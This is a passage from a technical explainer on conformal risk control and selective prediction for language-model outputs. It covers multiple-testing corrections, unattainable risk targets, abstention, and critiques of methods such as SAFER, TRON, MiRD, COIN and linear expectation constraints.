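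For ten thresholds and 100 questions, D is 14 percentage points, which exceeds the 10% target. With 1,000 questions, D is 4.5 points, and the corrected rule accepts a threshold with up to 53 failures. Bonferroni at δ = 5% accepts up to 75, even though it gives the stronger guarantee. For a fair comparison, the tests can run at α = 9.09% and δ = 1%, which implies an average risk of at most 10%. Bonferroni then accepts up to 63 failures, still more than the corrected rule. For 0/1 losses on a small grid, hypothesis tests can therefore be better even when a user needs only the average guarantee. The correction is loose because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, and Aldirawi and colleagues also give versions that take the variance into account.

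One test of the correction to conformal risk control (CRC) used a model that finds objects in photographs. The loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for more than three detections. The test used 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target risk of 33%. Over 3,000 random splits, the measured risk exceeded the target in about 48% of splits with plain CRC and about 1% with the corrected version. The correction raised the average number of detections from 5.1 to 8.7, while the monotone version of the loss gave 12.6.

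Plain CRC's average risk was close to 33%, and a rule that controls only the average will often exceed the target in single splits, so the 48% does not show that plain CRC failed. The corrected rule's exact guarantee does not clearly apply. D is about 3.8 points here, so the fallback threshold needed a risk of at most 29.2%, but its measured risk was about 32%.

### Choosing among whole drafts

A filter that deletes doubtful claims from a finished text can leave gaps, such as a missing step in a proof. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or discards whole drafts instead. The model writes 20 drafts for each prompt, and GPT-4o rates each claim between 0 and 1, assuming the earlier claims are correct. A draft's score is the product of its ratings. The system discards every draft that scores below a threshold τ, then picks at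 random from the remaining drafts and the option to abstain, which is always available. Before any drafts are discarded, abstaining has a probability of 10% and each draft has a probability of 4.5%.

The loss is the probability that the system returns a draft with at least one false claim. If four drafts remain and one of them has a false claim, the loss is 4.5 / (10 + 4 × 4.5), or 16%. If a stricter τ then removes two of the correct drafts, the loss rises to 4.5 / (10 + 2 × 4.5), or 24%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the monotone version of the loss, which counts 24% at the lower τ as well. They report that this made the results only slightly more conservative in their experiments. It also lets them search over all values of τ, whereas fixed-sequence testing would have required them to choose a grid before they knew how the scores were spread.

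The exact guarantee covers a system that writes 20 new drafts for each prompt and chooses among them in this way. For a system that keeps sampling until a draft passes, the guarantee holds only as the number of calibration drafts grows without bound. Emmenegger and colleagues simulated such a system with at most 50 attempts per prompt and, as a worst case, counted a false answer whenever the attempts ran out. The risk stayed within the target when the initial probability of abstention was 10% or 20%, but exceeded the stricter targets when that probability was much smaller.

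In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote biographies of 682 people and other entities and solved 500 MATH problems. Each of ten random splits used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. The new method and a claim-deleting filter by Mohri and Hashimoto both met their targets on average. On the MATH problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target required at least 60% of responses to be free of false claims. The new method lost fewer complete solutions, and a larger share of the solutions it returned were complete as the target became stricter.

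For the biographies, the result depended on how the evaluation treated abstentions. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the new method's biographies above the filter's when only answered prompts counted. When abstentions counted too, the filter scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above none. The biographies that the new method returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those left by the filter.

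## Limits set by finite sampling, and what happens when no threshold is valid

In the running example, every correction procedure run in a sensible order found a threshold to deploy. A company with fewer graded questions, a weaker model or a stricter target may find none. This is calibration-level abstention, which happens before the system has answered any users, unlike input-level abstention. The valid set can be empty because there are too few labels or because the model too often fails to produce a right answer. Collecting more labels fixes only the first problem.

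### Too few graded examples

The smallest possible p-value with n questions is (1 − α)ⁿ, which occurs when none of them is a miss. At α = 10% this is 0.052 for 28 questions and 0.047 for 29, so a single test at δ = 5% needs at least 29 questions. A Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds raises the minimum to 51 questions.

| Target risk α | Minimum for one test | Minimum for ten tests with Bonferroni |
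|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

Fixed-sequence testing needs only the numbers in the middle column, however long the sequence.

At these minimum sizes, a single miss fails the test. At α = 10%, allowing one miss requires 46 questions, and allowing two requires 61. A filter with a true risk of 5% has no misses on 29 questions only 23% of the time, so a company that grades 29 will usually reject a good filter. With 200 questions, the test allows 12 misses, and the same filter passes about 80% of the time.

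### Questions the model never answers correctly

Suppose that a model never produces a right answer to 8% of questions, and that each draw has a 30% chance of being right on the rest. After s draws, the probability that no draw is right is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.7ˢ

This is 23% after five draws, 11% after ten and 8.1% after 20. A filter can only remove answers, so no threshold can bring the miss risk below these figures. This model therefore cannot meet a 5% target, whatever the number of labels or draws.

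*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives such a floor for split conformal prediction and names three ways to lower it: changing the number of draws, the decoding scheme, or the rule for combining answers. In the example, draws after the twentieth remove almost no misses, because nearly all the remaining ones are on questions the model never gets right.

The two causes can also combine. A 10% target is attainable here with 11 or more draws, but only narrowly. With 20 draws and 100 calibration questions, the filter that keeps every sample passes the test only about 9% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,400 calibration questions.

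A company can find out which cause applies by counting the misses with every sample kept and computing a lower confidence bound on the risk. Eight misses in 100 questions give a 95% lower bound of about 4%, so a 5% target might still be attainable. With 80 misses in 1,000 questions, the lower bound is 6.6%, so the company needs a better model or a looser target.

### How high the floor is in practice

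*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Llama-3.1 models of two sizes produced no admissible answer to TriviaQA questions. It graded answers either by a similarity score with a cut-off or by entailment, where a second model judges whether one answer implies the other without contradiction.

| Model and grading rule | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
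| 8B, similarity of at least 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

For the smaller model, the grading rule matters far more than the number of draws. Lenient grading makes strict targets nominally attainable, but it may do so by accepting wrong answers that resemble the right one.

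Harder questions raise the floor much further. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on six datasets. In 16 of the 18 model-dataset combinations, fewer than 90% of the questions had a matching answer among the samples. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 53% on PopQA and 37% on SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions. Over all six datasets, the share rose only from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with Qwen3-32B.

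Azizi's system targets 90% coverage but returns answers even when it can't reach that target. In 16 of the 18 combinations, its coverage exactly equalled the share of questions for which at least one sample matched the right answer. On SimpleQA, the "90%" sets from Qwen3-8B therefore contained the right answer only 37% of the time. Azizi states the formal guarantee only for questions whose right answer is among the samples. The system also returns every sampled answer when there are too few calibration examples to compute a threshold. This fallback is safe for a classifier, because the full set of labels includes the right one, but a set of sampled answers may not.

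### How SAFER chooses the number of draws

Wang and colleagues designed SAFER to detect unattainable targets. Its first stage calibrates the number of draws, and its second calibrates a filter:

1. Draw M answers to each calibration question and grade them.
2. For each budget s from 1 to M, count the questions with no admissible answer among the first s draws, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss risk.
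3. Choose the smallest budget whose bound is at most α. If even M draws fail, return nothing.
4. Keep only the calibration questions with an admissible answer within the chosen budget. On these, set the filter's threshold with the CRC rule and a second target, β.

The filter scores each answer by the negative logarithm of its probability and discards those that score too high.

Take 200 calibration questions for the model above, with α = 15% and at most 20 draws. The bound is below 15% when there are 21 misses or fewer. If the misses match their expected values, rounded to whole numbers, the scan runs as follows:

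| Draws per question | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses out of 200 | 47 | 27 | 23 | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| Passes at α = 15% | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

SAFER chooses ten draws. At α = 10%, the limit would be 12 misses, so no budget would pass and SAFER would return nothing. With ten draws, 179 questions go on to the second stage. For β = 10%, the filter may remove every correct answer for at most 17 of these questions, since (17 + 1)/(179 + 1) is exactly 10%.

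Wang and colleagues also use "abstention" for a calibration question on which none of the M sampled answers is correct. When the system is in use, nobody can recognize such a question, and the user receives wrong answers.

### Why the scan over budgets needs no correction

SAFER can test 20 budgets, each at the full level δ, and deploy the first that passes. This is valid for the same reason as the uncorrected scan of the simple filter's thresholds. Every budget uses the same sequence of draws, so adding draws never increases the number of misses. An unsafe budget can therefore pass only if the largest unsafe budget also passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

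The proof by Wang and colleagues omits this step and applies the bound for one fixed budget directly to the chosen budget. Their conclusion holds as long as the draws are nested. If a company drew fresh answers for each budget, the number of misses could rise by chance from one budget to the next, and each unsafe budget would have its own chance of passing by luck. The company would then need a correction, such as fixed-sequence testing from M downwards.

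### Whether the combined guarantee holds with 95% confidence

A right answer reaches the user only if sampling produces one and the filter keeps one. If the two stages fail with probabilities of at most α and β, the overall miss risk is at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

or 23.5% in the example. Wang and colleagues state that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. Their proof, however, bounds the second stage only in expectation, as the CRC rule does. In a single calibration, the filter's risk can exceed β almost half the time, and δ does not cover this.

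The problem often goes unnoticed because the true first-stage risk is well below its limit. In the example, it is 10.6% at ten draws, while 15% is allowed. But the claim can fail badly. Suppose a model answers 96.5% of questions correctly on every draw and the rest never, and let n = 1,000, α = 5%, β = 40% and δ = 5%. One draw passes the first stage if there are at most 38 misses, which happens in 73% of calibrations. If the filter's scores are finely spread, its risk on the answerable questions then averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The overall risk exceeds the bound of 43% in about 27% of these cases, or about 20% of all calibrations, which is four times δ.

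A company that needs the outer 95% can instead test each pair of budget and filter threshold as one configuration, as Quach and colleagues do with their three thresholds. This requires only one target risk.

### What the SAFER experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For TriviaQA they used 2,000 questions, half for calibration, with α = δ = 5%. The table gives the average miss rate of the final sets and its standard deviation over random splits for three of the five models.

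| β | Bound | Llama-3.1-8B | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 8.4% ± 1.4 | 8.9% ± 1.3 | 7.7% ± 1.0 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 13.2% ± 1.6 | 13.8% ± 1.6 | 12.5% ± 1.5 |
| 20% | 24.0% | 22.7% ± 2.0 | 23.2% ± 1.9 | 22.2% ± 1.8 |
| 40% | 43.0% | 41.8% ± 2.0 | 42.3% ± 2.1 | 41.0% ± 2.2 |

Every average miss rate is below its bound, which supports a guarantee on average. But 95% confidence requires that at most 5% of calibrations exceed the bound, and in ten of the twelve entries the bound is within one standard deviation of the average. If the results were roughly normally distributed, OpenChat at β = 40% would have exceeded its bound in about a third of the splits. Some of the variation between splits comes from measuring the miss rate on only 1,000 test questions, so the share of calibrations whose true miss rate exceeds the bound is uncertain.

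With GPT-4o mini on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the spread was much larger. At a bound of 47.5%, the miss rate averaged 39.0% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The filter for this model scored answers by how often they recurred among the samples. This score takes few distinct values, so a small change in the calibration data can cause a large change in the threshold.

The filter shortened the answer sets. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a β of 10% reduced the average from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The ScienceQA table mistakenly lists bounds of 52.5% to 70% for α = 5%, but these belong to α = 50%. The correct bounds range from 9.75% to 43%, and the measured averages also meet them.

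### TRON and the questions it leaves out

SAFER's two stages follow those of TRON, an earlier system that *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced for models that answer questions about videos. TRON records how many draws each calibration question needs to produce its first right answer, and uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest count as the number of draws for new questions. A second quantile then sets a filter based on how often each answer recurs. The combined bound is again α + β − αβ, but the paper claims it only on average.

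TRON requires every calibration question to have a right answer among its samples. For the model above, that means leaving out the 8% of questions it never answers correctly. On the rest, seven draws miss a right answer 8.2% of the time, so TRON would set the number of draws to seven for a 10% target. But across all questions, seven draws miss a right answer 15.6% of the time.

The SAFER paper's comparison shows this effect. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA and a target of 3%, TRON's miss rate was above 6% when the test set included questions with no right sample. SAFER stayed below every target it accepted. The test broke TRON's stated premise, so the result is evidence against that premise rather than the mathematics. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say TRON overlooks that finite sampling may never yield an admissible answer and that some risk levels are unattainable.

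Counting a question with no correct sample as needing infinitely many draws would repair TRON's first stage, because the question could then stay in the calibration set. With a large calibration set, the quantile for the example would be 11 draws at a 10% target and infinite at a 5% target, in which case the user should abstain.

### Estimating the floor from the calibration set

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, fix the number of draws and keep every calibration question. A question with no right sample counts as a miss at every threshold, and the CRC rule sets the threshold on the full set. If k₀ of the n calibration questions have no right sample, their estimate of the lowest attainable risk is

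k₀ / (n + 1)

Their theorem states a coverage guarantee for any target α at or above this floor. But their threshold rule requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, and the number of misses k is never below k₀, so the lowest usable target is (k₀ + 1)/(n + 1). With eight such questions out of 100, the stated floor is 7.9%, but the lowest usable target is 8.9%. At a target of 8.5%, which is above the stated floor, no threshold satisfies the rule. The discrepancy arises because the derivation bounds the unknown loss on the new question by 1, but the formula for the floor omits that 1.

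The omission hardly affects their experiments because, with about 2,000 calibration questions per dataset, the gap was only 0.05 percentage points. Across six datasets and five models, average coverage typically fell short of the required level when the target risk was below the floor, and closely matched or exceeded that level when the target risk was above the floor. Li and colleagues also found that additional draws lowered the floor by progressively smaller amounts.

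MiRD includes the missing term. Hu and colleagues show that the probability of finding no right sample is at most the expected value of (k₀ + 1)/(n + 1). They do not abstain when this is high, but add it to the overall bound. If F is that expected value and α is the target for the filter alone, the overall miss risk is at most

α + (1 − α)F

For the model above with 20 draws and a filter target of 5%, this is about 13%. The user always receives a system, but the guaranteed limit on its risk may be higher than the user wanted.

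To set the filter, MiRD scores the reference answer to each calibration question by how rarely it appears among the samples. A question with no right sample gets the highest score, 1. Hu and colleagues assume that these scores are exchangeable with the score of a new question that has a right sample. This cannot be exactly true, because a right answer that appears among the samples scores below 1. The mismatch is harmless because the extra scores of 1 can only raise the threshold and make the filter keep more answers.

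Hu and colleagues report that MiRD's sampling bound is much tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound. With five draws, the 8B model and a similarity cut-off of 0.6, MiRD's bound averaged 4.91% and the measured failure rate 4.86%. The two bounds give different guarantees, however, because MiRD's holds only on average and Clopper–Pearson's holds with 95% confidence.

| Method | Calibration questions with no right sample | Response to an unattainable target | Guarantee |
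|---|---|---|---|
| TRON | left out | does not detect it | on average, if every question has a right sample |
| SAFER | counted when choosing the budget, left out when setting the filter | returns nothing | high confidence for the budget, on average for the filter |
| Li and colleagues | counted as misses at every threshold | declares the target infeasible | on average |
| MiRD | given the highest uncertainty score | reports a higher overall bound | on average |

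### Saying that the answer may be missing

Another option is to mark in the output that the right answer may not be among the samples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label, "Everything Else", that stands for all answers the model has not drawn. A set with this label always counts as containing the right answer, so any target is attainable. Such a set gives the user very little information, however, so the method is designed to use the label as seldom as possible. Abstention then happens on individual questions instead of at calibration.

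*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte that if a model's error rate μ is above the target α, any distribution-free method must withhold at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers. An ideal system would reach this minimum by withholding only wrong answers until the error rate among the rest is α. With μ = 8.1% and α = 5%, the minimum is 3.3%.

Real systems abstain much more often, because they cannot tell exactly which questions lack a right sample. Noorani and colleagues estimate the probability of an unseen answer with the Good–Turing method, which uses the share of draws whose answer appears only once. Twenty different answers in 20 draws suggest that many more remain unseen. But when a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, no answer appears only once, so the method gives no sign that the right answer is missing.

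Azizi compared several detectors on 29 combinations of models and datasets. The target was 90% coverage, counting a missing answer as covered when the abstention label was added. The Good–Turing rule added the label to 88% of questions, and the right answer was missing in 37% of those cases. Azizi's own detector added it to 46% of questions, and the right answer was missing in 57% of those. Both met the target on average, but the Good–Turing rule adds the label too often to be of much practical use.

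### What δ means when a procedure may return nothing

The guarantee limits how often a calibration returns an unsafe threshold, but not the share of returned thresholds that are unsafe. If every threshold on the grid is unsafe, a valid procedure returns a threshold in at most 5% of calibrations, and every threshold it returns is unsafe.

Suppose 1,000 companies each test one filter on 100 questions, with α = 10% and δ = 5%, so a filter passes if it has at most four misses. Some of the filters have a true risk of 3% and pass 82% of the time. The others have a true risk just above 10% and pass 2.4% of the time.

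| Companies with a safe filter | Safe filters deployed | Unsafe filters deployed | Unsafe share of those deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 409 | 12 | 3% |
| 100 | 82 | 21 | 21% |
| 10 | 8 | 23 | 74% |
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 100% |

The guarantee holds in every row because at most 24 of the 1,000 companies deploy an unsafe filter. How much a company should trust a filter that passed depends on how plausible it was before calibration that the model could meet the target, and the company cannot determine that from the calibration data alone.

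A guarantee on average risk offers even less protection in this situation. If the true risk is 12% with every sample kept, CRC with a 10% target and 100 questions still returns a threshold in 23% of calibrations, and all of these thresholds are unsafe. The guarantee holds because the other 77% of calibrations count as having no misses.

SAFER's results on vision-language models may show this kind of selection. Wang and colleagues used MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions about images. An even split leaves about 108 questions for calibration, where a 10% target permits at most five misses, or 4.6%. On the test half, however, the average miss rates at this target were 8.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 9.2% for InternVL2-8B. A likely explanation is that the 10% target was accepted mainly in splits whose calibration half happened to be easy. Splitting a small fixed pool exaggerates the effect, since an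 easy calibration half leaves the harder questions for the test half. Wang and colleagues report the averages without saying how many splits made SAFER return nothing.

Repeating the test after no threshold passes also weakens the guarantee. A company that rewrites its prompt, grades 100 new questions and tests again until something passes is testing many settings, so it needs a correction. It can divide δ among the attempts, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

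Loosening the target on the same data is safer if the company keeps to one setting. For the filter that keeps every sample from all M draws, the Clopper–Pearson bound holds with 95% confidence, whatever target the company tried first. If this filter misses on 81 of 1,000 questions, a company that failed to certify a 5% risk can still report, with that confidence, a miss rate of at most 9.7% and decide whether that is good enough to deploy.

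## Error rates among the answers a system keeps

Many systems show either one answer per question or none. The user then wants to know how often the answers shown are wrong, so a guarantee that a set of answers contains the right one is of little use.

### A low joint rate can hide a high selective risk

Two error rates describe such a system. The joint rate is the probability that a question ends with an answer that the system keeps and that is wrong. The selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system keeps it. They are linked by

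selective risk = joint rate / share of answers kept

If a system keeps 900 answers to 1,000 questions and 90 of them are wrong, its joint rate is 9% and its selective risk is 10%. A system that keeps only 200 answers to the same questions, 90 of them wrong, has the same joint rate but a selective risk of 45%.

The joint rate is easier to control, because the 2022 CRC rule applies to it directly, as it did to voting among reasoning chains. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a system that translates robot instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the wall". The system passes a translation to the robot's planner only if its score is good enough. On the hardest instructions in one of the languages tested, the translator was wrong 30.9% of the time. With a joint target of 10%, the system kept about 77% of the translations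 and the joint rate was 8.8%, so about 11% of the kept translations were wrong. For another language and a weaker translator, the system kept 34.7% of the translations at the same target, so up to about 29% of those could be wrong without the joint rate exceeding 10%.

A filter can meet a joint target even if its score is useless. The weaker translator was wrong about 48% of the time, so a filter that kept a random 20% of its translations would have a joint rate of about 9.6%, even though about 48% of the translations it kept would be wrong.

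The joint rate is the right measure when the total number of errors matters, as in a factory that counts faulty robot actions per 1,000 instructions, but a person deciding whether to believe an answer they have been shown needs the selective risk.

### An exact test with a random sample size

The null hypothesis for a threshold is now that its selective risk is above α. The relevant sample is the answers that the threshold keeps, and their number N varies from one calibration set to another. The Binomial-tail test still works. At a fixed threshold, each calibration question independently ends in one of three ways: the system keeps a right answer, keeps a wrong one, or keeps none. Among the questions with a kept answer, each answer is wrong with the same probability, the selective risk. Given N, the number of wrong answers K is therefore Binomial, and the p-value is

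P(Binomial(N, α) ≤ K)

This p-value is valid for every possible value of N, so it is also valid overall. As before, the questions must be independent, and each may contribute at most one answer.

The minimum sample sizes from the previous section apply here to kept answers instead of questions. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, a threshold needs at least 29 kept answers, all of them right. If it keeps one answer in ten, the company will need about 290 questions on average to get that many.

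### Stricter thresholds can be less safe

In the planet example, the share of wrong answers among those kept rose when the filter became stricter. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* gives an example showing that the selective risk over a whole population can rise in the same way. When the model's answers are sorted from most to least confident, the first 10% are all correct, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all correct and the last 40% all wrong.

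| Share of answers kept | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |

A company that tightens the filter from 60% to 20% triples its selective risk. The wrong answers in the second band could come from a common misconception that the model repeats with high confidence.

The uncorrected scan that was valid for misses therefore does not work for selective risk, and the company needs a multiple-testing correction.

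### From Bonferroni to a fixed order

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed selection with guaranteed risk in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). This procedure sets a classifier's confidence threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the classifications it keeps stays below a target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe their procedure as similar, except that it uses fixed-sequence testing instead of a Bonferroni correction. They think Bonferroni may be too conservative when there are many thresholds.

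Their application is automatic grading. A language model acting as a judge decides which of two texts is better, and the loss is 1 if it disagrees with the human verdict, which is the majority verdict where several people judged the pair. The judge's confidence comes from a method called Simulated Annotators, which prompts the judge several times, typically five. Each prompt includes a few example verdicts, taken from a different human annotator where the data allow it. The confidence score is the average probability that the judge gives to its preferred text. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4, this score separated agreement from disagreement better than the model's ordinary probability did, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.642 to 0.723, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

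To save money, the system starts with Mistral-7B as the judge. If Mistral-7B's confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if necessary. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold, the system gives no verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that reach it, and each of the three calibrations uses a third of δ.

The researchers compared this with a simpler baseline that uses GPT-4 alone and picks the most permissive threshold whose observed disagreement is below the target. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits with δ = 10%. A run counts as a success if agreement on the test pairs reached the target.

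| Data and target agreement | Pairs judged, baseline | Successful runs, baseline | Pairs judged, cascade | Successful runs, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena), 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chat answers (Auto-J), 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The baseline failed in about half the runs, as expected of a rule set to meet the target exactly. The cascade met its 90% success rate while judging about as many pairs as the baseline. On ChatArena with a target of 80%, a cheaper version, which prompted each judge only once, evaluated 77.6% of the pairs at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. Human annotators also disagreed more on the pairs the system left unjudged, where an average of 81.5% sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs it judged.

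In that cheaper version, agreement on the test pairs averaged 80.2%, barely above the target, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure. With 500 calibration pairs, about 390 would get a verdict, and even a single test at the 10% level would require about 83% agreement among them. The average on new pairs should therefore have been clearly above 80%.

The written proof also has two gaps. First, it bounds the risk at a fixed threshold but applies the bound to the threshold that the procedure chooses. The argument for fixed-sequence testing fills this gap if the grid of thresholds and its order are fixed in advance. Second, the proof for the cascade treats the first judge's threshold as fixed when the second judge is calibrated, although both calibrations use the same data. Using a separate calibration set for each judge would fill this gap.

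### Where the sequence should start

Jung and colleagues start at a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and then lower it. The selective risk is usually lowest at the starting threshold, but so is the number of kept answers. The following invented example has 200 graded questions and α = 10%.

| Threshold | Answers kept | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 | 0.282 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 0.080 |
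| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 4 | 0.0056 |
| 0.60 | 160 | 9 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 200 | 24 | 0.855 |

At δ = 5%, a sequence that starts at 0.99 stops immediately, because 12 right answers out of 12 are too few to show that the risk is below 10%. The company gets no threshold, although three of the later ones would have passed. A sequence that starts at 0.90 accepts all three, so the company can deploy 0.60. Bonferroni uses a cut-off of 0.0083 for each of the six tests and accepts only 0.80, but its result does not depend on a starting point.

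Starting from the permissive end does not solve the problem, because a threshold of 0 keeps every answer and fails whenever the model's overall error rate is too high. A high overall error rate is the usual reason for having a filter.

The company must choose the starting point without looking at the calibration results. It can use a separate batch of ungraded questions to estimate how many answers each threshold keeps, because counting kept answers requires scores but no grades. It can then start at a threshold that it expects to keep enough answers. In the example, 29 kept answers are the minimum and allow no errors, so a starting point that keeps 60 to 80 is more sensible. If the company has no such batch, it can divide δ among several starting points.

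### COIN and the largest passing threshold

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) applies the same test to question answering. The model gives its most likely answer to each question, and the system uses an uncertainty score to decide whether to keep it. For open-ended questions, the default score is semantic entropy, which is high when ten sampled answers differ in meaning. COIN computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on the selective risk at each uncertainty threshold and looks for the largest threshold whose bound is at most α. The paper calls the selective risk the false discovery rate, where false discoveries are wrong answers, not unsafe thresholds.

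The paper describes the threshold search in two ways. Its formula requires the bound to be at most α at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. If the grid of thresholds is fixed in advance, this is fixed-sequence testing, which needs no Bonferroni correction, as the paper correctly says. If the formula is applied to every possible threshold, however, it never returns one, because the strictest thresholds keep no answers and their bound is 100%. The implementation section instead selects the largest threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. That search has no correction for multiple testing, and the proof in the appendix covers only a single fixed threshold.

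Suppose the score is uninformative, and every answer has just over a 10% chance of being wrong whatever its score. Every threshold is then unsafe at a 10% target. A company sorts 100 calibration answers by score and tests every possible cut-off. This is the same calculation as checking an ordinary p-value after each new question, which earlier gave an 11.5% chance of a false acceptance. The search therefore returns an unsafe threshold more than twice as often as δ = 5% allows. With an informative score, the excess is probably smaller because most unsafe thresholds then fail the test clearly.

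The experiments are not precise enough to settle the question. Wang and colleagues tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice and trivia questions, and five vision-language models on MM-Vet. Averaged over 100 random splits, the error rate among kept answers stayed below the target. With a target of 15% on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice set, COIN kept 85% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-14B. This was 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole calibration set.

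The paper counts a run as keeping no right answers if its test error exceeded the target. This explains why, for Vicuna-13B at a 25% target, the version with Hoeffding's inequality reportedly kept 92% of the right answers, 13 points more than the version with the exact bound. Without that rule, it could not have kept more, because Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the exact one and so never permits a larger threshold. At least 13% of the runs with the exact bound must therefore have exceeded the target.

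That is more than δ = 5%, but it does not contradict the guarantee. Half the data was used for testing, so the test error was about as noisy as the calibration error. If a threshold is at the limit of what the exact test allows, the error measured on such a test half exceeds the target about 12% of the time.

### Linear expectation constraints and their counterexample

Exact tests provide confidence in a single threshold, but they keep fewer answers. Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues introduced a less strict method, linear expectation constraints (LEC), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. LEC aims only at an average guarantee that the expected number of wrong answers kept, divided by the expected number of answers kept, is at most α. Both expectations are averages over calibration sets as well as new questions.

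The method turns this ratio into a sum. A kept right answer counts −α, a kept wrong answer counts 1 − α, and a discarded answer counts 0. If the system keeps any answers at all, the ratio is at most α exactly when the expected count per question is at most 0. LEC therefore sorts the calibration answers by confidence, adds up the counts, and chooses the most permissive threshold at which the sum is at most −1. With K wrong answers among N kept, the condition is

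K − αN ≤ −1, or (K + 1) / N ≤ α

At α = 20%, five right answers are enough, whereas the exact test at δ = 5% needs 14.

The conversion to a sum is correct, but the sum rises with every wrong answer and falls with every right one. It is therefore not monotone, and the CRC proof does not apply. According to *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration*, the LEC proof assumes that the loss on a new question equals, on average, the loss over a set that includes the calibration questions. Exchangeability does not justify this, because the method chose the threshold to perform well on the calibration questions.

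The four bands above provide the counterexample. Take n = 25 and α = 20%, and suppose the calibration set contains 3, 1, 12 and 9 answers from the four bands. After 16 answers, one of them wrong, the sum is −2.2. The next answer comes from the last band and is wrong, which raises the sum to −1.4, and one more wrong answer would raise it to −0.6. LEC therefore keeps 17 answers. On average, this cut-off keeps about 64% of the population, where the selective risk is 21.9%.

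Other calibration sets lead to safer thresholds, and LEC returns no threshold in 54% of cases. The researchers enumerated all 3,276 possible combinations of band counts with exact arithmetic to find the average. LEC keeps 26.0% of answers on average, and the ratio of expected errors to expected kept answers is 20.8%, above the 20% target. The LEC paper's formula can also be read as allowing thresholds between the observed scores, which would raise the ratio to 25.0%.

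An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and the researchers examined 33 combinations of distribution and sample size before choosing this one. The example refutes the theorem but does not show that LEC usually fails. The researchers also ran LEC on real questions from three datasets, with four models and five targets. The pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 settings. In four of those 21, all on TriviaQA, the whole 95% interval for variation between splits lay above the target.

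### SC-LEC and the comparison with simple tests

The same paper proposes a fix called SC-LEC, which starts from a threshold already known to be safe and loosens it by a limited amount. The company first uses a separate graded set to find an anchor, a threshold whose expected count per question is at most −η with 95% confidence. The margin η is large if the anchor keeps many answers and few of them are wrong. The company then uses a final calibration set to choose how far to go beyond the anchor, up to a limit of h further calibration answers.

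The limit follows from a worst-case calculation. With n final calibration questions, a new question falls within the extra range with probability at most h/(n + 1). Each extra answer adds at most 1 − α to the count. Apart from a small allowance for the chance that the anchor looks bad on the final calibration set, the expected count stays at or below 0 if

h ≤ η(n + 1) / (1 − α)

In one run with Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA and a 20% target, the margin was about 0.081 and n was 2,738, which allowed 275 extra answers. Across 100 runs, allowing extra answers raised the average share of answers kept from 67.3% to 77.5%. About 23% of the extra answers were wrong, but the error rate among all kept answers was 7.8%.

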